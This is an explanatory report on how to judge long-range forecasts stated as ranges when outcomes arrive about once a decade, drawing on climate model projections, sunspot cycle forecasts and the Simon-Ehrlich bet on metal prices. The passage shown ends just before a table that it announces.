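# How to judge a long-range forecast given as a range when outcomes come about once a decade

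## What a range forecast claims, and why slow outcomes make it hard to judge

A range forecast gives a best guess for a quantity that nobody can yet measure, and an interval in which the forecaster expects it to fall. Weather services, central banks and climate scientists all publish such forecasts. Some can be checked the next morning, but others concern outcomes that come about roughly once a decade, such as the height of the next peak in solar activity, the warming of the next ten years or the next large earthquake on a particular fault. These slower forecasts are hard to judge because the usual check is to collect many of a forecaster's ranges and count how often the outcome fell within them, and someone who forecasts decades may live to see only four or five results.

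### The parts of a range forecast

Suppose a forecaster expects some quantity to be 100 and gives a 90% range of 80 to 120. The 100 is the *central estimate*, the forecaster's single best guess. It is usually a mean or a median. The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the British government's official economic forecasts, aims for this kind of balance. Its *Do you take a deliberately cautious view in your forecasts?* puts the chances of an outcome above and below the forecast at 50% each.

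The interval from 80 to 120 is the *stated range*. The 90% attached to it means the forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the outcome will fall between those two values. Forecasters commonly leave equal chances on either side, which here would be 5% below 80 and 5% above 120.

A range means little unless the forecaster also gives the probability that the outcome will fall inside it. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, give the example of a forecast that tomorrow's high will lie between 70 and 76 degrees Fahrenheit. The forecaster may be almost certain of this in settled weather but give it only even odds in changeable weather, and the public cannot tell which is meant. The Bank of England has published two kinds of inflation chart that look much alike but whose ranges carry different probabilities. From 1993 to 1996 it drew a shaded band around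 its central projection, as wide on each side as the average size of its past errors. According to the Bank's *The Inflation Report projections* (1998), inflation should normally have landed inside that band just over half of the time. For the later "fan charts", Elder, Kapetanios and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*, explain that inflation should fall somewhere within the whole fan on 90 occasions out of 100. Inflation should therefore have fallen outside the old band just under half of the time, but should fall outside the fan only one time in ten.

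*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's stated ranges. Over a long run, 90% ranges should have 90% coverage. *Calibration* is the broader idea of agreement between stated probabilities and how often things happen, and coverage is one way to check it. A forecaster is badly calibrated if their 90% ranges hold only 60% of outcomes, or if they hold every outcome for centuries.

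*Sharpness* is how narrow the range is. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) treats calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. Anyone can therefore measure the sharpness of "80 to 120" on the day it is published, but must wait for outcomes to measure calibration. A *tail outcome* is one near the edge of the forecast distribution or beyond the stated range, such as 119 or 125 in this example.

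### Outside the range, and inside it

Suppose the quantity comes out at 125. This is outside the range, but it doesn't by itself show that the forecaster's probabilities were wrong. Someone who gives 90% ranges expects one outcome in ten to land outside them. A forecaster who gives such ranges for ten unrelated quantities, with every probability exactly right, will still see at least one miss about 65% of the time.

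The argument that a miss shows a forecast was wrong goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, and Dawid (2014) restates it in *On Individual Risk*. When something happens that a hypothesis made improbable, either the hypothesis is false or an improbable event has occurred, and Fisher held that we can largely discount the second possibility. This argument is strong if the event had a one in a thousand chance, but weak if the chance was one in ten, as it is for an outcome outside a 90% range. A judge who relied on it in that case would reject a tenth of all good forecasts.

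Now suppose the outcome is 103. Falling inside the range doesn't yet make the forecast a success, because a wide enough range will contain any outcome. A second forecaster who gave 0 to 1,000 for the same quantity would also have been right, as they would for nearly any other result. A forecast can also be too narrow. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) notes that a forecast that puts all its probability on a single point is perfectly sharp and probably poorly calibrated. Gneiting and colleagues set out the field's working principle, which is to look for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

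Coverage alone will not identify poor forecasts, as a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number representing the current state of the weather, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on that number. One simulated forecaster knew the current state and used the correct curve. Another ignored it and issued the long-run spread of outcomes every time, as someone with only the historical record would. Two more knew the state but distorted their forecasts in different ways.

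| Simulated forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% ranges | Average width of those ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the current state, uses the correct curve | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Knows the state, makes one of three errors at random | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Knows the state, blends in a shifted curve | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Uses the historical record only | 90.7% | 4.65 |

After 10,000 outcomes, the width of the ranges could distinguish the best possible forecaster from one who had learned nothing about the present, but coverage could not. Comparing widths is fair only because all four forecasters had coverage close to 90%, and it took a long run of outcomes to establish that. With a single outcome, nobody knows whether a forecaster's coverage is close to 90%, so nobody can tell whether a narrow range reflects knowledge or overconfidence.

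Some forecasts also succeed because the question was easy. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives the examples of predicting that world population will exceed 5 billion in ten years' time and of giving a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. A forecaster could build a flawless record from such questions. The usual safeguard is to compare the forecast with a *benchmark forecast*, a simple prediction such as "no change" or the historical average, which an impressive forecast should beat. The forecast verification guide hosted by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, uses the word "skill" only for accuracy relative to a benchmark.

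### Thousands of outcomes, or one

A forecaster who gives a chance of rain for one place every day collects about 3,650 outcomes in a decade. Researchers can collect far more by pooling many places. For *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), Bickel, Floehr and Kim gathered almost 13 million rain probabilities from three American providers, covering 734 weather stations over two years.

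With that much material, even small faults are visible. In the warm half of the year, the National Weather Service's three-day forecasts gave rain an average chance of 15.8%, but rain fell 21.9% of the time. Most of the service's probabilities failed a strict test of calibration. Both findings are open to dispute. The service often posted no figure when the chance of rain was small, and Bickel and colleagues counted each blank as zero, which may explain part of the gap. Their test also treated the forecasts as independent of one another, which they concede is untrue and makes the test too strict. If a forecaster had only one outcome, there would not be enough evidence to begin arguing about a gap of six percentage points.

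A smaller sample, of a hundred or so outcomes, can also be enough to tell a sound way of stating uncertainty from an unsound one. Over several months, Murphy and Winkler had two experienced forecasters in Denver give 50% and 75% ranges for daily high and low temperatures, making 132 forecasts. The 50% ranges contained 60 of the outcomes (45.5%), where 66 were expected, and the 75% ranges contained 97 (73.5%), where 99 were expected. Chance could easily produce differences that small. Two other forecasters instead gave probabilities for ranges of fixed width, and Murphy and Winkler found those probabilities considerably too high on average.

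Economic forecasters have fewer outcomes to check their ranges against. Elder and colleagues compared six years of the Bank of England's fan charts with actual inflation and growth, and judged the sample too small for strong conclusions.

The extreme case is a forecaster who gets one outcome per decade. If their 90% ranges are correct, the first miss comes on average at the tenth forecast, after a century. If the ranges are much too narrow and hold only half of all outcomes, the forecaster still passes the first test half of the time. A fair verdict plainly needs more outcomes than one career will supply, and a later part of this report covers how many.

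A philanthropic funder wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts made ten or more years ahead, so Muehlhauser looked for their track record. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from past exercises. A properly designed new study would take at least ten years to produce results. Even the psychologist Philip Tetlock's well-known study of expert political judgment had only a few ten-year results when he published it in 2005, though it included questions with horizons of ten and 25 years.

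Besides slow outcomes, Muehlhauser found forecasts too vague to mark as true or false, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Other forecasts came with no stated confidence, and some forecasting exercises had no benchmark and apparently no plan for anyone to check the results. Unlike the slow outcomes, these faults are within the forecaster's control, and they make forecasts just as hard to judge.

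### Contradicted, supported, untested

"Right" and "wrong" are poor words for what a judge can conclude from so little. Three verdicts serve better.

A forecast is *contradicted* when the outcome was so improbable, on the forecaster's own figures, that it meets a *rejection rule*, which is set before the outcome and specifies which results will count against the forecast. In the invented case, if the forecast follows a bell curve, an outcome of 160 had a chance of less than one in a million, so it would contradict the forecast under almost any sensible rule. An outcome of 122 is outside the range but probably doesn't contradict the forecast.

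A forecast is *supported* when it gave what happened a clearly higher probability than a serious rival did. Suppose the rival is a benchmark of "about the same as last time", with a range of 40 to 80 because the last value was 60. An outcome of 103 then supports the forecast, because the forecaster expected a value like that and the benchmark gave it almost no probability.

A forecast is *untested* when the evidence doesn't count for or against it. The outcome may not have arrived, or the wording may be too loose to compare with anything. A forecast can also be untested when the outcome falls inside its range, if the benchmark's range contains the outcome too. If last time's value had been 95, with a benchmark range from 75 to 115, the same outcome of 103 would fall well inside both ranges. After a decade, we would have learned almost nothing about whether the forecast was better than assuming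 no change.

The CAWCR guide warns that a single probabilistic forecast is difficult to verify, and recommends checking sets of them. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) calls the probabilities of one-off events "fundamentally unknowable", but shows that where two models of such probabilities substantially disagree, the data can be used to falsify and improve at least one of them. That procedure needs many cases, so it gives no direct help with a single decade, though it does suggest looking at where rival forecasts differ. One outcome is enough to count heavily against a forecast when the forecaster gave an event a probability close to zero and it happened, so what a single result can settle depends on how much the forecaster ruled out.

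### The forecast, its method and its author

A verdict also needs to specify whether it applies to the forecast, the model or the forecaster. People go from "the forecast missed" to "the model is broken" to "she is a bad forecaster", but each step needs its own evidence.

A forecast is one set of probabilities for one quantity, and its method is whatever produced them. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability comes from a method that selects facts about the situation and turns them into a number. He discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Nothing that happened to her could have shown that 87% was the right figure, but the outcomes of other women given that figure by the same method can show whether the method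 deserves trust. Höltgen holds that nobody can validate a method by comparing individual predictions, but that good calibration in the past gives some reason to trust its next prediction. This can help in judging forecasts of slow quantities, because a method used to forecast a decade ahead may also have produced forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

A forecast's author has to be judged separately, because authors use more than one method and sometimes override them. In Bickel and colleagues' study, The Weather Channel had human forecasters adjust its forecasts for one to six days ahead but published unedited computer output for days seven to nine. The eight- and nine-day forecasts did worse than quoting the average frequency of rain would have. Longer lead times make forecasting harder, but they cannot explain this result, since the company could have quoted the average instead. The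 fault lay with the method used for those days, and a single grade for the company would have hidden it.

A forecaster can also be at fault when the method is sound. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes quality, the match between forecasts and outcomes, from consistency, the match between forecasts and the forecaster's own judgment. An earlier study had found that The Weather Channel artificially avoided forecasts of 50%. If a forecaster believes the chance is 50% but publishes a different number, for whatever reason, improving the model will not fix the inconsistency.

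### The judge's steps

1. Fix what was forecast: the quantity, the central estimate, the range with its probability, any conditions, and the starting point from which to measure.
2. Read the outcome: how far out it lies, and whether the forecast or a rival gave it the higher probability.
3. Count the evidence, and ask how many independent outcomes there really are.
4. Distrust short trends and conveniently chosen starting points. If the forecast is of a date, work out what the years without the event show.
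5. Use whatever arrives before the outcome does.
6. Set the rejection rule. It comes last here because it draws on all the other steps, but the judge has to write it down before the result is known.

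## Fixing what was forecast, the starting point and the reference period

Someone who already knows the outcome can usually find a reading of the forecast that suits it. The protection is to write the forecast out in full before looking at any result, and to settle six things:

1. The quantity, and the dataset (including its version) that will supply the outcome.
2. The central estimate and the stated range, with the probability that the forecaster gives to the range.
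3. The issue date, after which the forecaster could no longer adjust the forecast.
4. The end date, when the judge will read off the result.
5. Any conditions on which the forecast depends.
6. The starting point, which may be a single date or a *reference period*, the span of years whose average counts as zero when measuring later changes.

For example, a forecaster might write in January 2027 that the average global surface temperature of 2031 to 2040 will be 0.45°C above the average of 2011 to 2020, according to the HadCRUT5 record as it stands in March 2041. The forecaster might add a 90% range of 0.25 to 0.65°C and the condition that no volcano erupts on the scale of Pinatubo in 1991. Few published forecasts are this complete. The judge has to fill in whatever the forecaster left open, and those choices can determine whether the forecast is judged right or wrong.

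### The quantity and the dataset

In April 2007 a panel of solar physicists convened by the American weather agency NOAA split over the height of the next sunspot peak. Some expected a sunspot number of 90, give or take 10, and others expected 140, give or take 20. The peak came in April 2014 at 81.9, inside the lower range and far below the higher one. But the figure listed for that peak today is 116.4, well above the lower range and just short of the higher one.

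The figure changed because the Royal Observatory of Belgium, which keeps the international count, moved the whole series to a new scale in July 2015. Observers had long multiplied their counts by 0.6 to match the lower counts of Rudolf Wolf, the Swiss astronomer who began the series in the nineteenth century. The revision dropped that factor and removed an inflation that had entered the record in the 1940s, when observers in Zurich were counting large spots more than once. Most of the older values therefore rose by about two-thirds, but recent ones rose by only about 40%, so no single multiplier converts the whole record.

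A judge of the 2007 forecasts can either take the outcome from the old series or multiply the forecasts by about 1.42, the same factor used to convert the outcome to the new series. Multiplying turns the lower range into 114 to 142, which contains the outcome of 116.4. Both methods favour the physicists who expected a weak peak, while comparing the unconverted forecasts with the new count would favour their opponents.

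A forecast and the observations can measure different things even when nobody has changed a scale. Climate model projections usually give near-surface air temperature over the whole globe. The observational records use air temperature over land but water temperature at the sea surface, because older measurements of air temperature at sea are inconsistent. Surface water warms a little more slowly than the air above it, so the observations would show less warming than the models even if every model were perfect.

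Cowtan, Hausfather and colleagues (2015), in *Robust comparison of climate models with observations*, measured the size of this mismatch. They recalculated global temperature in 84 simulations from 36 models as the observational record does, using air temperature over land and ice and water temperature over open sea. This "blended" temperature rose about 95% as much as the air temperature.

The figure fell to about 91% when they also copied the usual practice of converting each place's temperatures into changes from a past average before mixing them. The further drop comes from melting sea ice. While a patch of sea is frozen, the record uses the temperature of the air above it, which has warmed a great deal. When the ice melts, the record switches to the temperature of the water, which has stayed close to freezing, and some of the warming disappears from the total.

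These corrections are small, but they matter because the forecast ranges are narrow. For 2011 to 2013, the observed temperatures fell below the 90% range of the models' air temperatures. When Cowtan and colleagues used the models' blended temperatures instead, the observations were at the lower end of the range in 2011 and 2012 and inside it in 2013. Using blended temperatures accounted for 38% of the gap between modelled and observed warming rates from 1975 to 2014, so the models still warmed too fast. But a judge who compared the models' air temperatures with the blended observations would have recorded a miss that was partly an artefact of the comparison.

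Older forecasts don't always allow this repair. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) estimated that blended trends were about 7% (±5%) lower than air temperature trends for 1970 to 2017. They could not calculate blended trends for the early models they were judging, because those models had no separate sea temperatures, so they could only warn that the comparison was probably biased against the models.

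Even a rough adjustment can change whether a forecast counts as a miss. Suppose a forecaster gave a range of 0.19 to 0.25°C per decade for air temperature, and the blended record shows 0.18, so the forecast appears to have missed. If the judge lowers both ends of the range by 7%, it becomes roughly 0.18 to 0.23, and the observed value falls just inside. Since the correction itself is uncertain, the judge can fairly conclude that the outcome was near the edge of the range.

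Geographic coverage needs the same care, because some records have gaps, notably in the fast-warming Arctic. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, compared its newer models with observations, it kept only the parts of each simulation where the observational record had data, according to the chart's caption.

### The probability and the conditions

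The IPCC describes many of its ranges as "likely", which in its Fifth Assessment Report meant a probability above 66% (Hawkins and Sutton, 2016, *Connecting climate model projections of global temperature change with the real world*). Suppose a judge mistakes two such ranges, for unrelated quantities, for 90% ranges, and both miss. The judge would put the chance of two misses at one in a hundred. Under the IPCC's definition it could be as high as about one in nine, so the misses would be little reason to reject the forecasts.

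Some apparent ranges carry no probability. In January 2008 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. used his blog to compare the IPCC's successive temperature forecasts with observations. One chart showed three curves from the IPCC's early work, and some readers took the outer two for the limits of a stated range. In Pielke (2008), *Verification of IPCC Temperature Forecasts 1990, 1995, 2001, and 2007*, he explained that the curves were separate forecasts, each assuming a different climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide). The IPCC hadn't given a range, so an outcome between the outer curves would not have counted as a success for one.

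A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of what will happen if a stated condition holds. Most long-range climate forecasts are conditional. The modeller calculates the warming that would follow from a particular path of emissions and other influences on the climate, but doesn't predict the path. If the actual path differs, the forecast can be wrong even though the model's physics is correct. A forecast can also be right because an error in the physics cancels an error in the assumed path. Hausfather and colleagues found this in several models from the 1970s, which responded too strongly to greenhouse gases but included only carbon dioxide.

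When a forecaster publishes several conditional forecasts together, a careless judge can reach different verdicts by picking different forecasts. In 1988 the NASA climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues published three scenarios: A, with high emissions; B, which they thought perhaps the most plausible; and C, with drastic cuts. By the end of 2017, A and B had projected more warming than occurred, and C had projected less. Someone could therefore choose A to argue that the models exaggerated warming, or C to argue that they were too cautious. The judge should establish which scenario's conditions came closest to being met by using records of emissions and other influences, without looking at the temperatures.

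Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 past projections. Ten were consistent, as published, with the observed warming, and 14 were consistent after adjusting for conditions that had not held. The worked verdict on the 1990 forecast explains this adjustment later. Such adjustments are fair only when the forecaster stated the condition at the outset, because a condition added after a miss can excuse any forecast.

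### Testing only from the issue date

In Pielke's comparison, the 1995 and 2001 forecasts matched the observations well, and the 1990 forecast looked too high. But the IPCC had started both the 1995 and 2001 forecasts in 1990. Of the 17 test years from 1990 to 2007, five had already passed when the IPCC issued the 1995 forecast, and 11 had passed when it issued the 2001 forecast. The 2007 forecast started in 2000, so its makers could already have seen the observations for every year then available to test it.

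Pielke likened this to predicting today's weather at six in the evening. He suspected that each revision had brought the forecasts closer to temperatures already on record, though he said he had no idea whether this was intentional. He proposed that a forecast should begin no earlier than the year it is issued.

The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the later study by Hausfather and colleagues, objected in the comments. He argued that Pielke had misread the 1990 forecast, that long-term projections should be compared with long-term trends, and that the comparison should include uncertainties. He thought the IPCC's forecasts would still look reasonable once these problems were corrected. Pielke had read the 1990 forecast as predicting about 0.6°C of warming by 2007. He conceded that the right figure might be as low as 0.45°C, but maintained that his conclusions stood.

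Schmidt's objections don't affect the rule about issue dates, which is sound whatever the IPCC's motives were. Modellers adjust their models partly based on past climate, so agreement with years before the issue date may show only that they had seen the data. The argument over whether the forecast was 0.6 or 0.45 is a separate warning, because two people who knew the subject well disagreed by a third less than twenty years after its publication, and no outcome could have settled their disagreement.

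The rule leaves fewer years for testing. Hausfather and colleagues followed it, testing each projection only from its publication to the end of 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. This left ten years for the 2007 forecast, which they kept out of their main analysis because the uncertainties over so short a period were too large. Pielke had foreseen this problem. The IPCC replaces its forecasts every five to seven years, before anyone can test them properly, and he urged it to go back to the old ones.

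Evaluators may have to decide which date counts as the issue date. One reader of Pielke's post used 1983, when the computer runs had begun, as the starting point for testing Hansen's 1988 scenarios. The publication date is the safer choice, because until then the authors could still have changed what they published.

### The reference period

Many forecasts are of a change, and a change has to start from somewhere. For global temperature the usual method is to take the average over a reference period and subtract it from every year's value:

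ΔT(t) = T(t) − T̄ref

Here T(t) is the temperature in year t, T̄ref is the average over the reference period, and ΔT(t) is the *anomaly*, or how much warmer or cooler that year was than the average. The judge does the same subtraction for the observations and for each model, using the same years.

It makes sense to work with anomalies because the models differ much less in how the temperature changes than in how warm the Earth is. Their figures for the Earth's temperature differ by up to 3°C, and the real figure is uncertain by about half a degree either way. Hawkins and Sutton found no robust link between how warm a model's Earth is and how much warming the model projects, so an error in the overall level matters little for a forecast of global warming.

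But the subtraction also moves each curve up or down by an amount that depends on the reference period. In this invented example, the same model is judged for the same year using two reference periods, with all temperatures in °C.

| | Average, early period | Average, late period | Year being judged | Change from early period | Change from late period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 14.0 | 14.1 | 14.6 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
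| Model | 13.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

Between the early and late reference periods, the model warmed by 0.3°C and the real world by 0.1°C. Measuring from the late period leaves out this error, so the model appears exactly right, whereas it has overshot by a third when measured from the early period.

Hawkins and Sutton compare the temperatures from many models to a bundle of stiff, wiggly wires, and the reference period to a short tube that all the wires must pass through. The tube holds the wires close together, but they can spread beyond its ends. Sliding the tube along the bundle shifts the wires up and down against one another, and a different wire may end up on top at the far end. A longer tube has to be wider, so it holds the wires less tightly. A tube one year long would have no width, since every wire can be made to pass through a single point.

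To show how much this matters for a verdict, they compared observed temperatures for the 145 years from 1861 to 2005 with simulations from 42 models. If the spread of the simulations represents uncertainty fairly, the observed temperature should be above the 75th percentile (the level that three-quarters of the simulated values fall below) in about a quarter of the years, or 36. It should be below the 25th percentile equally often, and in the top 5% and bottom 5% for about seven years each. The table gives the number of years they counted with each reference period.

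| Reference period | Below 5th percentile | Below 25th | Above 75th | Above 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Expected* | *7* | *36* | *36* | *7* |
| 1861–2005 | 4 | 37 | 35 | 3 |
| 1861–1890 | 8 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 1911–1930 | 0 | 10 | 68 | 13 |
| 1961–1990 | 2 | 31 | 27 | 1 |
| 1980–1999 | 1 | 27 | 21 | 0 |
| 1976–2005 | 0 | 19 | 35 | 1 |
| 1986–2005 | 1 | 18 | 25 | 1 |

Changing the reference period from 1861–1890 to 1911–1930 raises the number of years in which the observations are above the 75th percentile from ten to 68, so the same models look too cool instead of too warm. The real world was evidently cool in those two later decades compared with the simulations, so setting both to zero there raises the observations relative to the simulations in most other years.

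Over the full period, the counts are 35 and 37, very close to what a reliable set of models should produce. Some of that balance is automatic, because the method makes the observed and modelled averages equal over the same years that are counted. The low counts in the outer columns are more informative, and suggest that the models' overall range was, if anything, slightly too wide.

The reference period affects forecasts as well as tests of the past. To project warming since the late nineteenth century, the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report added two parts:

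warming since 1850–1900 = observed warming up to the reference period + modelled warming after it

A later reference period replaces more of the models' simulated past warming with observed warming and leaves less time for their projections to diverge, which narrows the range. Under one mid-range emissions scenario, Hawkins and Sutton found that the median date for reaching 2°C was 2049 with a reference period of 1861 to 1890, 2052 with the full period from 1861 to 2005, and 2063 with the most recent period they tried. A forecaster could therefore narrow the range by moving the reference period forward, without having learned anything new about the climate.

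No reference period is perfect. A long period averages out natural ups and downs, but a recent one has better measurements. Hawkins and Sutton consider the latest 20 years reasonable for projecting global temperature, and think that rainfall, which varies more, needs a much longer period. Their main advice is that anyone who draws a numerical conclusion using one reference period should check whether it holds with others.

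Hawkins and Sutton describe a 2013 newspaper article that declared official forecasts of warming catastrophically flawed, based on a chart that used one particular reference period. When they redrew the chart with four different reference periods, the latest decade of observations shifted within the models' range but stayed towards its lower end each time. The finding that warming had been slower than most models projected was therefore robust, but the size of the shortfall depended on the reference period. Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing rates of warming, which need no reference period, but rates measured over short spans have their own faults, which a later part of this report discusses.

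The same advice applies to anything a forecaster has left open. If several readings of the forecast are reasonable, the judge can try them all. A verdict that holds under every reading is safe, but if the verdict changes with the reading, the forecast is so far untested.

### A wager on five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich made a bet about the coming decade. Ehrlich believed that a growing population would use up the planet's resources and drive their prices up. Simon believed that people would respond to high prices by finding new supplies and substitutes, and that prices would therefore fall in the long run. He invited Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away.

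Ehrlich and two colleagues chose a period of ten years and a notional $200 each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the basket cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. All five prices fell, and in October 1990 Simon received a cheque for $576.07.

The bet was easier to judge than most forecasts. It named the quantity, the starting date and the end date, and the contract would lapse if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. The result still depended a good deal on its terms. The cheque implies that the basket lost 58% of its value, but *Luck or Insight?*, published by Human Progress, a project of the libertarian Cato Institute, puts the fall at 36%. The lower figure presumably comes from average prices for each year, whereas the bet used prices on particular dates.

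The end date also had some influence. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) points out that nickel and chromium would both have shown a rise if the bet had ended in 1989. As for the condition, American troops had been in Saudi Arabia since August 1990, but their war with Iraq didn't begin until January 1991.

*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) tested whether Simon's win was luck by rerunning the bet for all 99 ten-year windows between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61 of them, although many people had taken Simon's win as proof that resources were not running out. Earlier reruns had favoured Simon more, but they used only some of the windows and stopped before metal prices rose steeply after 2000. The real bet covered one of the 15 worst decades for Ehrlich in the record, and his best was 1998 to 2008.

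Human Progress reached the opposite result by using a different measure of price. It extended the record to 2019 and divided each price by the hourly pay of blue-collar workers, which gives the cost of the metals in hours of work. Simon then came out ahead in just over half of the windows. When it also applied the war clause, dropping 37 windows because of the two world wars, Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror, Simon's share rose to about 70%.

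| How the bet was rerun | Windows | Won by Simon | Won by Ehrlich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years, 1900–2008, adjusted for consumer prices | 99 | 38.4% | 61.6% |
| Twenty-five years, 1900–2008, adjusted for consumer prices | 84 | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| Ten years, 1900–2019, in hours of work | 110 | 54.2% | 45.8% |
| Ten years, in hours of work, without wartime windows | 73 | 69.9% | 30.1% |

The first row is closest to the bet the two men made, because their contract adjusted prices for inflation but not for wages. Pricing metals in hours of work instead measures what workers can afford, which will tend to favour Simon whenever wages outpace prices. The last row depends on counting undeclared wars, which the contract's wording may or may not have covered.

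Even the first row is weaker evidence than 99 windows would suggest, because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten years and the record holds only about ten separate decades. One episode can therefore affect many windows. The historian Paul Sabin finds that Ehrlich would have won in 63% of the ten-year windows, largely because commodity prices collapsed after the First World War, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking*. A bet that starts when prices are unusually low will probably end with higher prices. When Our World in Data scored each metal separately and used only whole decades, each man won about half the time.

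In *Better lucky than good* (2022), Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski treated the bet as a financial position in which Simon had in effect sold Ehrlich's basket of metals short and would profit if its price fell. This let them assess how well each man had chosen, given what he could have known in 1980. According to their main findings, as quoted in the blog post *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), Simon took a needless risk by letting Ehrlich pick only a handful of materials. He should have insisted on as many as possible, because a few prices can easily go against a general trend. Ehrlich would still have lost with a more varied basket, but might have saved a few hundred dollars.

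They also simulated the metal prices many times. Simon won 37% of the simulated bets and Ehrlich won 63%. These results are close to the count by Kiel and colleagues, but they aren't independent support for it if the simulations were based on the same historical record, as they presumably were.

Ehrlich's forecast for the decade was wrong on all five metals. He hadn't stated any probabilities, so nobody can work out how much the result should count against him. But he had chosen the metals and the period himself, so he had little reason to object to the test.

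We can learn much less about scarcity from the result. Suppose, using invented figures, that a basket of metals has a 50% chance of being cheaper in real terms after ten years if prices move at random, and a 60% chance if Simon's theory is right. Simon's win would then be only 1.2 times as likely under his theory as under random movement. A single decade could have provided strong evidence only if one of the theories had made a fall in prices very unlikely over that time, but both men were arguing about the long run.

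Prices also respond to much besides scarcity. Kiel and colleagues include business cycles, political upheaval, cartels and speculation among the other causes. Tin, whose price fell by more than 60%, is an example. An international council of governments had been buying tin to support its price, and when the council ran out of money in 1985, the price collapsed, though there was no more tin in the ground than before.

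Our World in Data finds that the real prices of the five metals have changed little overall since 1900, although the world now produces about 40 times as much copper each year and 250 times as much nickel. This longer record is better evidence for Simon's view than his winning the bet, because over a century scarcity has time to appear and temporary shocks even out. But it covers only five metals, and Ehrlich's worries were wider.

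After losing, Ehrlich said that the bet meant nothing and that the metals would go up eventually, according to a column by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows. A forecast that prices will rise "eventually" has no end date, so no outcome can contradict it. Ehrlich added that he worried most about the planet's declining capacity to protect itself from human impacts, which metal prices don't measure.

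Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet, on whether 15 trends would worsen between 1994 and 2004. The trends included global temperature, carbon dioxide, cropland per person and deaths from AIDS. Simon refused, saying this was like betting on the condition of a running track when his forecast was about the athletes' times. He would have lost on 11 of the 15, according to an article published by the American Institute for Economic Research, whose author had studied the offer with two colleagues. If the period were extended to the latest available figures, he would have lost on nine. Although Simon and Ehrlich could agree on how to measure the price of tin, they never agreed on which measurements would show whether humanity was running short of resources.

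## Reading a single outcome: how far out it lies and which forecast it favours

The Sun's activity rises and falls over about eleven years, and astronomers number the cycles from one that began in 1755. In 2019 an international panel convened by NOAA and NASA forecast that Solar Cycle 25 would peak at a sunspot number between 105 and 125, with a central estimate of 115. The peak came in October 2024 at 161, according to *Solar Cycle 25 reached its maximum in October 2024*, published by SIDC, the solar data centre at the Royal Observatory of Belgium. The forecast and the observed peak are both 13-month averages on the scale that the observatory introduced in 2015, so the judge can compare them directly.

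The outcome was 36 above the top of the range. The panel also missed the date, but by only a month. It had expected the peak between November 2024 and March 2026. How much the miss in height should count against the panel depends on the probability it gave its range and on what other forecasters predicted.

### Whether the panel gave its range a probability

In December 2018 the co-chairs of the Solar Cycle 25 Prediction Panel invited forecasts from other scientists and announced that the panel would recommend a consensus "including confidence limits", as Upton (2018), one of the two, wrote in a newsletter for solar physicists. NOAA's slides give the panel's preliminary forecast of April 2019 as 95 to 130, with no probability. The official statement of December 2019, NOAA's *Solar Cycle 25 Forecast Update*, gives a margin of eight months either way for the date of the peak but none for its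 height. The panel's slides give the height as "115 ± 10", again without a probability.

NOAA now explains on its website that the "error bars" mean the panel expected a maximum that "could be between 105-125", but it doesn't give the probability of the maximum falling in that range. It does give probabilities for a newer forecast on the same page, where shaded bands show the ranges that the sunspot number has a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of falling within.

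Users of the forecast had the same difficulty. Shambaugh (2024), in *Doing Battle with the Sun*, compared the predictions available to a satellite company. His table gives confidence levels of 68%, 90% or 95% for several rival forecasts, but only a plus-or-minus figure for the panel's.

The one hint about what the range meant is that Upton and Hathaway (2023), in *Solar Cycle Precursors and the Outlook for Cycle 25*, gave the error as one standard deviation when they combined three of their own forecasts. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and on a bell curve about 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the centre. If Upton's panel did the same, 105 to 125 was a 68% range. This is the most likely reading, but it is a guess about what a dozen people meant, so the judge should work out the result under other readings too.

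### How far out the outcome was

The tail probability is the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome at least as extreme as the one observed, which here means a peak of 161 or higher. To calculate it, the judge first expresses the miss in standard deviations:

(161 − 115) / 10 = 4.6

On a bell curve, the chance of an outcome 4.6 or more standard deviations above the centre is about one in 470,000. If the panel meant a 90% range, which extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, the standard deviation was smaller, at 10 / 1.645, or about 6.1 sunspots, and the outcome was 7.6 standard deviations above the centre.

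The panel didn't specify a curve, so the bell curve is the judge's assumption. Large forecast errors are often more common than a bell curve implies, so the last column of the table repeats the calculation with a standard fat-tailed curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), stretched so that the range keeps the same probability.

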